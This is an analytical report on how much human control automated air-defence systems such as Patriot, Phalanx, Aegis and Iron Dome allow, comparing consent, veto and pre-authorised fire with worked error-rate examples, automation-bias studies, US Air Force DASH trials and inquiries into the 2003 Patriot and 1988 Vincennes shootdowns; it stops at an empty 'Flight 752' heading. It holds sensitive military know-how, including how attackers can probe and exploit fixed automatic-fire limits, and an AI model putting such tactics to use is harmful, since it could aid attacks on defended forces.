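Even an accurate classifier can give a misleading confidence figure. Many classifiers are trained on roughly equal numbers of each class, so their percentages are right only when friendly and hostile tracks are equally common. If such a classifier labels a track 99.9 percent likely to be hostile when friends outnumber enemies by 4,000 to 1, the real chance is about 20 percent. To correct the figure, someone has to estimate the current mix of friendly and hostile tracks, and that estimate may also be wrong.

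## Consent, veto and pre-authorised fire

Once software has labelled a track hostile, the weapon's settings determine whether a person must agree before it fires. Consent keeps a human in the loop, because a person must approve each shot. With batch approval, one decision covers a group of tracks. A veto puts the human on the loop, with a few seconds (the veto window) to stop a shot the system has chosen. With pre-authorised fire, the system fires automatically at any track that meets conditions a commander set beforehand, such as limits on speed, bearing and position. The commander can also limit how long the permission lasts. Pre-authorised fire is often combined with a veto, for example through a stop button.

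### How existing systems divide control

Patriot offers both consent and veto. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode as almost all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which a crew can influence an engagement as it unfolds. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step.

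In 2003, after a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft, commanders improvised by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before someone had taken a second look. Returning the launchers to "ready" was then in effect an order to fire at whatever the computer had selected. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" intending only to prepare them, and one fired. Patriot later gained a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

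Phalanx, the gun that protects ships at close range, also has two modes. In manual mode the computer recommends firing and the operator fires. In automatic mode the computer does both, though the operator can override it. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes an automatic engagement in which the search radar picks up a missile at ten miles, a second radar locks on at five, and the gun opens fire at about two. The operator has about 16 seconds between lock-on and gunfire to stop the engagement if the missile is flying at 300 m/s, and less than six if it is flying at 850 m/s.

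In automatic mode, the crew influences Phalanx mainly through its settings. The system ignores contacts that are moving away, cannot turn enough to hit the ship, or fly slower or faster than limits the operator can adjust. It does not use IFF, so an approaching friendly aircraft can meet the same conditions as a missile. The crew also decides when to switch the gun on. In 1987 the American frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby because nobody expected an attack. Two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 of its crew.

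The Dutch Goalkeeper gun works in much the same way but does check IFF. Against a missile at twice the speed of sound, it reportedly needs 5.5 seconds from detection to kill, and it fires as the missile closes from 1,500 m to 300 m. That leaves a supervisor less than four seconds before the gun starts firing.

Aegis divides control more finely, through doctrine statements, which are rules that the crew enters into the ship's computer. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification covering combat systems in general, describes people entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. In an invented example, one statement might tell the system to fire two missiles at any track that flies below 100 m, closes faster than 250 m/s, comes from the east and does not answer IFF. Another might tell it only to recommend a shot at slower tracks. According to a reader's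 notes on Paul Scharre's book *Army of none*, Aegis operators write and test these doctrines themselves, rather like programmers, but still trust the automation only when they have to.

Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and recommends a shot only if people or facilities are in danger. It has manual and automatic modes. In 2020 the US Defense Department said the system always had a person in the loop, while some analysts cited by Watts and Bode call it fully autonomous. A person in the loop may still have little time to think. In March 2018 Iron Dome fired interceptors in response to machine-gun fire from Gaza. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said there had been five seconds to decide. He blamed "system over-sensitivity" and said nobody had made an error. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum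 decision time to prevent rubber-stamping, but would exempt time-critical defences.

Some vetoes give operators less control than the term suggests. Watts and Bode classify the operator of France's Crotale missile system as having a time-limited veto, but the description they quote mentions only an option to override the software's choice of sensor. For India's ballistic missile defence, they quote an official who said people would need to intervene only to abort.

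Artillery provides a simple example of batch approval. In 2003 the US Army fired shells that each released two submunitions, which searched an area about 150 m across for vehicles and struck what they found. The crew chose the area but not the individual vehicles. In air defence, a batch can change after approval, for example when a friendly fighter chasing a group of drones appears on the screen as part of the group. The software should therefore apply the approval only to the tracks the operator saw, and let the operator remove one track from the batch. If 2 percent of tracks labelled hostile are friendly, a batch of eight has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one friendly track, and rejecting the whole batch would spare up to seven attackers.

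The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links radars and launchers that used to work only within their own batteries. An operator can use it to engage a target that only another unit's radar can see. The system can also provide a second sensor for checking a track, but consent then depends on a network that an enemy may jam.

With some new interceptor drones, the last human decision may come at launch. Ukraine's Octopus is designed to need no approval after launch, so the crew's main choices are when and where to send it.

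| System and setting | What people decide beforehand | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Which mode to use | No shot |
| Patriot, automatic | Which mode to use and whether launchers are ready | Shot |
| Phalanx, manual | Speed limits | No shot |
| Phalanx, automatic | Speed limits and when to switch it on | Shot |
| Aegis | The conditions and response in each doctrine statement | Depends on the statement |
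| Octopus | When and where to launch | The interception goes ahead |

### When the operator answers too late

Consent and veto give the same result when the operator always answers in time. If the operator does not answer, a system that requires consent holds fire and may let a missile through, while a system subject to veto fires at whatever target it has selected.

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 shots, 900 at attackers and 100 at friendly aircraft it has mislabelled. An operator who answers in time judges 90 percent of each group correctly. The operator answers within 5 seconds in 20 percent of cases, within 10 seconds in 60 percent and within 20 seconds in 90 percent.

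| Time to answer | Consent: attackers not fired at | Consent: friends fired at | Veto: attackers not fired at | Veto: friends fired at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 738 | 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 10 s | 414 | 6 | 54 | 46 |
| 20 s | 171 | 9 | 81 | 19 |
| No limit | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

With 10 seconds, the operator fails to answer in 400 cases, 360 involving attackers and 40 involving friends. If the system needs consent, it fires in none of these cases and leaves all 360 attackers alone, whereas if the operator only has a veto, it fires in all of them, including at the 40 friends. The veto is therefore better unless firing at one friend does more than nine times as much harm as failing to fire at one attacker. The same threshold applies to any shot at a track that is 90 percent likely to be hostile. In peacetime the mix might be reversed, with 900 friends and 100 attackers, and a veto with the same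 10 seconds would lead to shots at 414 friends.

The table also shows that the supervisor may add little. In every row, the operator's vetoes stop as many shots at attackers as at friends, because a 10 percent error rate on 900 attackers produces as many vetoes as 90 percent accuracy on 100 friends. Such a supervisor helps only if hitting a friend is worse than missing an attacker. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, as in ship self-defence. The 5-second row supports this for consent, under which the system does not fire at 738 of the 900 attackers.

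But the calculation assumes that late answers are spread evenly across tracks, and doubtful tracks probably take longer to judge. If the operator answered for only 30 of the 100 friends within 10 seconds, instead of 60, a veto would let the system fire at 73 of them instead of 46. The calculation also assumes that people are equally alert in both modes, which is far from certain.

### Launching first and deciding in flight

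A crew can gain time by launching at once and deciding while the interceptor is in the air. Patriot allows this, since an operator can abort a missile after launch. In the earlier example, a ship that wanted two chances at an 850 m/s missile had no time to decide before launching, but its first interceptor flew for 12 seconds. If an abort command has to arrive two seconds before impact, the operator has ten seconds to stop the shot. With the error rates above, the results match the 10-second veto row. If the crew had to approve every shot before launch, it would lose the first of its two shots against each of the 900 attackers.

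Designers must still choose what the interceptor does if the operator does not respond. If it carries on unless someone aborts it, the operator has a veto. If it destroys itself unless someone confirms the target, the operator's consent is required, with more time to answer, but each late answer also wastes an interceptor. Even correct aborts use up interceptors. In the example, one launch in ten is at a friend, which may be an acceptable waste, but in the peacetime mix nine in ten would be.

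The abort command needs a working link to the missile, and an attacker may jam that link. Gun rounds cannot be aborted after firing, and a Phalanx round covers 2 km in about two seconds. Launching at a false track can also be dangerous, even when nothing is there. Hawley writes that the Patriot missile that was launched after the "ready" order in 2003 switched on its seeker, looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a friendly fighter. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to abort the missile, a recommendation Hawley considered hindsight.

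### Changing the rules during an attack

The amount of human control can vary with the number of targets. In the earlier example, an operator who needed 15 seconds per track could approve 16 in four minutes. A system could therefore require consent for up to 16 tracks. If there were more, the software would handle the excess, starting with the tracks it had classified with the most confidence. An attacker who knew this rule could trigger automatic fire by sending 17 cheap decoys. The crew would also need to know at every moment which tracks the software might fire at, and the crew with the Patriot launchers on standby lacked that knowledge.

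Cowen and Williams propose a similar "variable autonomy", and they also want automation to warn people before it fails. Their example is an unmanned boat that keeps its speed by running its engine harder when weed fouls the propeller. Unless the display shows that the engine is running harder, the supervisor may notice nothing until it can no longer compensate. A radar could likewise warn its crew when jamming makes a track hard to hold, and the system could switch from automatic fire to consent while the track was still usable.

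In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) also favour adjustable autonomy, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more automation when time is short. But a fast, unidentified track near an airliner's route is both risky and urgent, and their rule does not settle whether such a case calls for more human involvement or more automation.

Another option is to let software use non-destructive measures by itself but require a person's approval to fire weapons. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can already jam, launch decoys and fire automatically. Suppose hitting a friend does ten times as much harm as failing to stop an attacker, and jamming a friend does one-tenth as much harm as that failure. By the earlier formula, firing requires a 91 percent chance that the track is hostile, but jamming requires only 9 percent. Trying jamming first works best against slow targets.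 During a 30-second wait to see whether it has worked, a 50 m/s drone comes 1.5 km closer, but an 850 m/s missile comes 25.5 km closer, almost the entire distance from the horizon to the ship.

The system could also require the operator's consent before firing inside protected corridors for friendly aircraft, rather than hold fire there altogether, because an enemy may learn the route. A 300 m/s missile takes 20 seconds to cross a corridor 6 km wide, which is long enough for the operator in the example to answer nine times out of ten.

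Rules should be strictest for targets that could carry people. A commander might allow automatic fire only at tracks faster than 1,500 m/s, which no crewed aircraft in service can reach, and require consent for anything slower. That would protect pilots and passengers, but crews would have to approve every shot at a cruise missile or drone, even in a saturation attack. The commander could relax the rule for drones if a camera or a second radar showed that the target was too small to carry anyone. In either case the rule should use measurements from independent sensors, because a rule based on the label "ballistic missile" would have allowed the 2003 shot at a false track.

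### Can people exercise judgement in advance?

Supporters of pre-authorised fire argue that it moves human judgement earlier without reducing it. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) writes that a human is "always in the loop" because people design autonomous weapons, choose their missions and decide where and when to use them. Deveraux proposes that trained staff complete a checklist before each use, covering where the weapon may fire, at what, and how long it may operate without human contact. The practice has a long history in air defence. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told the UK Parliament that British forces had used such systems within set limits for decades.

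Bode (2021) argues in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of automated air defence have gradually weakened meaningful human control over particular uses of force. Annett and Giordano agree with Deveraux that judgement moves into design and policy, but say this removes deliberation at the moment of action.

How much that matters depends on what an operator could have learned in the final seconds. An operator with less than four seconds at a Goalkeeper console may see only the label the software has already used. A decision made the day before is probably at least as good, because the commander had time to consult others and test the settings on recorded air traffic. An operator facing a slow drone might have three minutes and a camera. No decision made the day before could have taken the camera image into account, so automatic fire gives up part of the judgement instead of moving it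 earlier.

The people who set the rules may also have been planning for a different kind of battle. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous and friendly aircraft fly. Hawley's early studies found its automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it was unreliable in unclear situations.

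### What a commander can foresee

A commander can estimate the risk of a pre-authorisation from the traffic it will cover:

*expected wrong shots = friendly flights per hour × hours in force × share that meet the conditions by mistake*

Suppose six friendly flights an hour cross the zone and one in a thousand meets the conditions by mistake. If the permission lasts ten minutes, the expected number of wrong shots is 0.001. Over a day it is about 0.14, and over 30 days about 4.3. With the same settings, the commander therefore accepts a much greater risk when the permission lasts longer. A larger zone has a similar effect because more flights cross it. Deveraux cites a former deputy defence secretary who said the Pentagon tested one autonomous munition successfully but never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

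Pre-authorisation is easiest to justify when the commander knows roughly what is coming. At Al Udeid in 2025, crews had hours of warning and knew which direction to face. A commander can often also know the flight schedule and the positions of friendly ships, but nobody can predict every damaged aircraft that will leave its corridor or every airliner that will change course. A short time limit on the authorisation reduces the chance of such surprises and forces someone to review the settings.

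Even known facts can go out of date within minutes. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In 1991 a Phalanx on USS Jarrett locked onto chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released against an Iraqi attack, and four of its rounds hit Missouri. A ban on firing towards friendly ships could have prevented both accidents, but only if the system had updated the forbidden bearings as the ships moved.

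An attacker can also discover fixed limits by sending cheap drones at different speeds and from different directions to see which ones draw automatic fire. A slow drone can then stay below Phalanx's minimum speed, but lowering that limit may expose friendly helicopters to automatic fire. Deception can also make a real missile appear to fall outside the limits. The jammer in the earlier example made an 850 m/s missile appear to close at 550 m/s, which would take it outside a rule for tracks faster than 600 m/s. False tracks that meet every condition can draw fire until the launchers are empty.

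Commanders can make it harder for false tracks to trigger automatic fire by changing the limits on pre-authorised fire often and requiring a second sensor to confirm each track. They can also cap the number of automatic shots, after which the system needs consent again. With a cap of four, 40 false tracks would use up four interceptors instead of 40. But in a real attack by 40 missiles, someone would have to approve more shots within seconds of the fourth launch.

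## How well people supervise automated air defence

Decades of research suggest that operators are less alert when they watch a machine than when they approve each shot. The comparison of consent and veto assumed they were equally alert. Little of this research comes from air defence, though, and much of it comes from cockpits, factories, hospitals and cars, where people face different displays and deadlines, so the figures may not hold at a missile console.

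### What watching does to people

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reviewed this research for the US Army Research Laboratory in *The Human Side of Automation*. One problem with supervising a machine is that attention fades. Vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people have difficulty watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean.

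That half-hour limit did not come from air defence crews, but their watches are much longer and mostly uneventful. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in that war, and about 60 batteries were in the field, so most crews probably never fired.

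People who only watch also lose situation awareness, the ability to notice what is there, understand it and predict what it will do next. They then take longer to detect a problem and to step in. Hawley and colleagues take this finding from a 1984 study of factory automation.

The few published figures on how many seconds people need to understand a situation come mainly from tasks other than air defence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their understanding improves up to about seven seconds. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on combat identification. No public study seems to have timed air defence crews both with and without warning of an attack.

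Even a short delay could cause the system to fire at many more friendly aircraft. The operator in the earlier example answered within 5 seconds in 20 percent of cases and within 10 seconds in 60 percent. If the same operator is taken by surprise and needs five more seconds to work out what is happening, only 20 percent of the answers arrive within a 10-second veto window, and the system fires at 82 of the 100 friendly aircraft instead of 46. A crew that expects an attack, like the one at Al Udeid, can do much of this work before the missile appears.

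Skills also fade without practice. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automation can become less proficient at flying by hand. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who suggested in 1987 that automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work manually. Later operators would not have those skills. Teamwork can decay too, because crew members have less reason to talk to each other. Regular simulator sessions help, but they cannot prepare crews for specific faults that no one has foreseen.

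### Hawley's work on Patriot crews

The most detailed public evidence from air defence comes from the Patriot Vigilance project, which Vane's question started. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train and operate. The project was a case study with no comparison group, and it did not measure how often crews missed errors.

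The team blamed the organisation more than the operators. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but training did not cover this. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the weakness, and nobody tested whether they could. Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed routines, which the Army's own board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills", and passed their evaluations by performing those routines well.

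In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley argues that monitoring an automated system can be harder than operating a manual one. A supervisor has to understand both the air battle and how the software is interpreting it, but gets less hands-on practice than a manual operator. More automation therefore often requires more expertise. Without that expertise, Hawley writes, the system is in effect fully automated, even if official policy requires "positive human control". In Hawley's experience, officials would say a system met this requirement when it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

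Hawley did not test the same crews in both roles, so the claim rests on the wider literature and on Patriot's record. Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in 2003. This forecast gives the claim some support, and more than an explanation written after the accidents would, although a paper that lists many possible problems is likely to include some that later occur.

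A test in 2006 provided further support. The Army had revised Patriot's software and wanted to try a larger fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, because it doubted that two people in a van could still manage engagements. The test unit completed its training events but did not reach the performance goals. Friendly-fire errors, and conditions that cause them such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. Because the operators were poorly prepared, the test also could not fairly show whether the new centre helped.

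Hawley advises replacing routines in training with difficult cases, including ones the crew has not been told to expect. Operators should learn how the software classifies tracks, how reliable it is and in what conditions it fails. Hawley and colleagues also suggest teaching manual operation first, so that operators can compare the automation with it. The Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still too short and that crews did not stay in the job long enough to become experts.

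Hawley wants soldiers to make the final decision to fire, not just agree with the computer. Hawley and colleagues say the operator's remaining tasks should form a coherent job, because people given only the tasks that weren't automated find it hard to picture what the system is doing. They also say the display should always show whether the person or the computer is responsible for an action. They cite a 1996 experiment, from general automation research rather than air defence, in which people did better when the division of work could change during the task than when it was fixed.

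Automatic fire may still be justified in some cases. Hawley considers a high level of automation necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, when operators who distrust the system and keep intervening could make the defence worse.

### Experiments on automation bias

Patriot crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a threat because the machine gave no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

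Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, examined automation bias in time-critical military systems in a 2004 conference paper. ARI cites it for the claim that people check recommendations less as time runs short. Cummings advised against high levels of automation in such settings because the systems are complex and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. This advice is hard to follow in missile defence, where the shortage of time is the main reason to automate.

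Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group on a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Each person made a first identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how they described the adviser's competence.

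In a survey of the public, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to a new system could make them more likely to over-trust it than no introduction would. But the respondents were not operators on duty, and the researchers did not set out to study time pressure because they considered its effects well established.

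In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 of whom completed the survey in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm.

Military education, which at West Point includes the use of AI, may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit. They answered about two years after the public survey appeared, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not require them to stay alert for hours.

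People can become worse at supervising automation when it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If software misjudges one track in a thousand and a crew handles 100 tracks per watch, the crew sees one error every ten watches on average. Crews would need years to learn from such errors on duty, so instructors have to create them in training.

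Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if its operator stops checking it. Suppose one system misjudges ten tracks in a thousand and its operator catches six of the errors, leaving four. Another misjudges one in a thousand and its operator, who has stopped checking, misses it, leaving one. But an enemy who discovers how to cause that error can repeat it, and the operator will not be checking.

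### The US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has compared people with AI in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The trials tested planning, such as choosing aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. They did not test decisions about whether to fire at an incoming missile. The first trial brought operators and software developers together in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

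| Trial | People | AI tools | Quality of the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | not given | seven times as fast | no more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3 | about 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | up to 90% faster | 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the figures for the first two trials. In DASH 2, the AI's errors were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

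The AI produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did, but someone still had to find the bad ones. If checking each plan takes a minute, producing and checking ten plans takes just over ten minutes, which is only about five times as fast as people. If 70 percent of the plans are valid, skipping the checks would restore the speed but leave three bad plans in every ten.

In the DASH 3 battle management experiment, the best tool was faster and more accurate than people. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from seven teams. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes conditions that put the people at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately stressed them and gave them unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of documents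 to remember. The team behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could use it. Producing a plan was also only one of 13 steps towards one that forces could carry out, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 2026 trials have so far produced fewer public figures. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early results from a larger trial in May again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on a trial that measured operators' workload. The trial's research lead said a well-designed team of people and machines could free up operators' mental capacity. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and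 the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that the same relief can encourage people to leave too much judgement to the machine.

The Air Force does not appear to have published how often operators spotted a bad AI plan, which would be the most useful figure for judging supervision. People who produced viable plans only 48 percent of the time under stress might also struggle to notice a subtle error in a plan they did not make.

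### Does oversight become a rubber stamp?

ARI argues that a person supervising a weapon under time pressure ends up approving its choices instead of making decisions. It would therefore require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, except in the time-critical defences mentioned earlier. ARI presents this as a bare minimum and says operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

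The evidence does not establish five seconds as a threshold for air defence. ARI relies partly on the driving study, and a road scene is very different from a screen of symbols. ARI also writes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot assess and override a recommendation in time. An operator who has the five seconds ARI proposes may therefore still be unable to exercise real control. Some of the Red Sea captains' decisions, at 9 to 15 seconds, fall within this ten-second limit, but those crews were expecting attacks.

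The Cipher Brief bases its version of the argument on the number of targets that Ukraine's software identifies, and gives no measurements of how carefully analysts check them. It also says that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza, where Israel used AI to help select targets. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators there had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. In both Ukraine and Gaza, people were selecting targets to attack, usually with more time than a missile defence crew has.

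A high approval rate is weak evidence that supervisors are rubber-stamping the software's recommendations. If the software makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, a supervisor who catches every error approves 99 percent, and one who checks nothing approves 100 percent. The Cipher Brief's proposal to audit how often people overrule the machine would therefore work best if the auditors knew which recommendations were wrong. In training, instructors could plant ten false tracks and count how many the crew rejected.

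*Summary AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that training, doctrine and certification can build in automation bias, and that efforts to reduce that bias can succeed but do not rule out accidents. Aegis crews write and test their own firing rules, so they have more reason to learn where those rules fail. But the two systems also differ in their equipment and surroundings, so the comparison cannot show how much of any difference in automation bias is due to training.

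CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The Cipher Brief recommends that displays show the software's reasons and a confidence score, so that people can concentrate on doubtful cases. As with flagged tracks, this helps only if the score is accurate.

A disagreement alert would instead warn the crew whenever the operator and the software reach different conclusions. In the earlier example with 900 attackers and 100 friendly aircraft, an operator who has enough time and is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with the software on 180 tracks, 90 from each group. If the operator's judgement prevailed, the defence would leave 90 attackers alone and fire at ten friendly aircraft. If a second, independent check that is also right 90 percent of the time settled the disagreements, the defence would leave nine attackers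 alone but fire at 19 friendly aircraft.

No public study seems to have tested such alerts with air defence crews. The alerts would also work only if operators judged for themselves before seeing the software's label, because someone who has already accepted the label will rarely disagree with it. An operator with three minutes to identify a drone could do this, but one with ten seconds to stop a ballistic missile probably could not.

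## Shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft

Inquiries into shootdowns provide some of the evidence that experiments lack, because they record what crews saw, believed and did in combat. Some crews accepted an incorrect identification from software, and others misread data that was largely correct. Official investigators have reported on the first four cases below. For the fifth, the loss of three American fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, public information still comes mostly from brief statements and anonymous sources.

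### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot batteries' mission in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries took part. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

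American batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The battery queried the Tornado's IFF and got no reply, most likely because the jet's transponder had lost power. The battery also had not loaded the codes for one IFF mode. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it had no direct link to its headquarters. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and launched in self-defence.

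The second was an American F/A-18, shot down on 2 April when an officer's order to ready the launchers set off the automatic launch described earlier. Accounts differ on what the software had detected. In 2007 Hawley wrote that it had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, and the board's summary also describes a misclassified aircraft. In 2017 Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor then homed in on a jet that happened to be nearby. The two versions suggest different remedies, because a better classifier might have recognised a real jet, but a second sensor is needed to show that a track created by interference is false.

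The two losses came from 11 American engagements, an error rate of 18 percent. With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain. If each engagement carried the same independent risk, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. The 18 percent is the share of engagements that were errors, not the share of friendly aircraft within Patriot's view that it fired at. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties.

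The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. It still wanted the Pentagon to repair the Mode 4 IFF system, create safe return corridors, improve the sharing of tracks between units, and give operators more oversight and control of major actions. That last change required new software, displays and training. In its full report, as quoted by Hawley, the board called for a more "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training with "unbriefed surprises". The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of" people with such limited training. Units had also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts at the battery and battalion consoles.

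After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, there was often too little time to get permission against ballistic missiles, and the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested. It protected friendly aircraft, but in another attack it could have kept Patriot units from intercepting a real missile.

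In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's newest combat system, but Captain Will Rogers, not the software, authorised the shot. The crew launched two missiles.

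Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and answering IFF with a civil code. Several people in the ship's combat centre had believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and picking up speed as it approached.

The mistake about the airliner's identity probably began with IFF. Bandar Abbas was both a civil and a military airport. An operator apparently left the range gate, the window in which the equipment accepted replies, over the airport while the airliner flew away from it. A military aircraft on the ground could then have sent the reply that the operator attributed to the airliner. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but this did not change the decision.

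The height error is harder to explain. The airliner climbed to about 4,100 m in just over seven minutes, so two readings half a minute apart would have differed by nearly 300 m. The large screens in front of the captain did not show height, so operators had to read it from smaller displays and compare successive numbers themselves. A change of track number may also have confused them. Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a number, and the network kept the one from Sides. Some later analysts think crew members asked about the Vincennes number after it had been reassigned to an American aircraft descending elsewhere.

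Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He considered firing when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about ten miles away, while the ship sent radio warnings, some on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Meanwhile, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard at high speed to bring a gun to bear.

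Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had probably distorted how people reported the data, a distortion it called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Two Iraqi missiles had hit USS Stark the year before, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July holiday. The captain of Sides, who was watching the same track but was not in the gun battle, judged that it was no threat.

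People on Vincennes interpreted new readings to fit what they already believed, so more time might have helped Rogers only if somebody had used it to check the aircraft's altitude again. The earlier comparison of firing and waiting leaves this out, because it assumes that each extra look supplies new evidence.

### Flight 752, 2020

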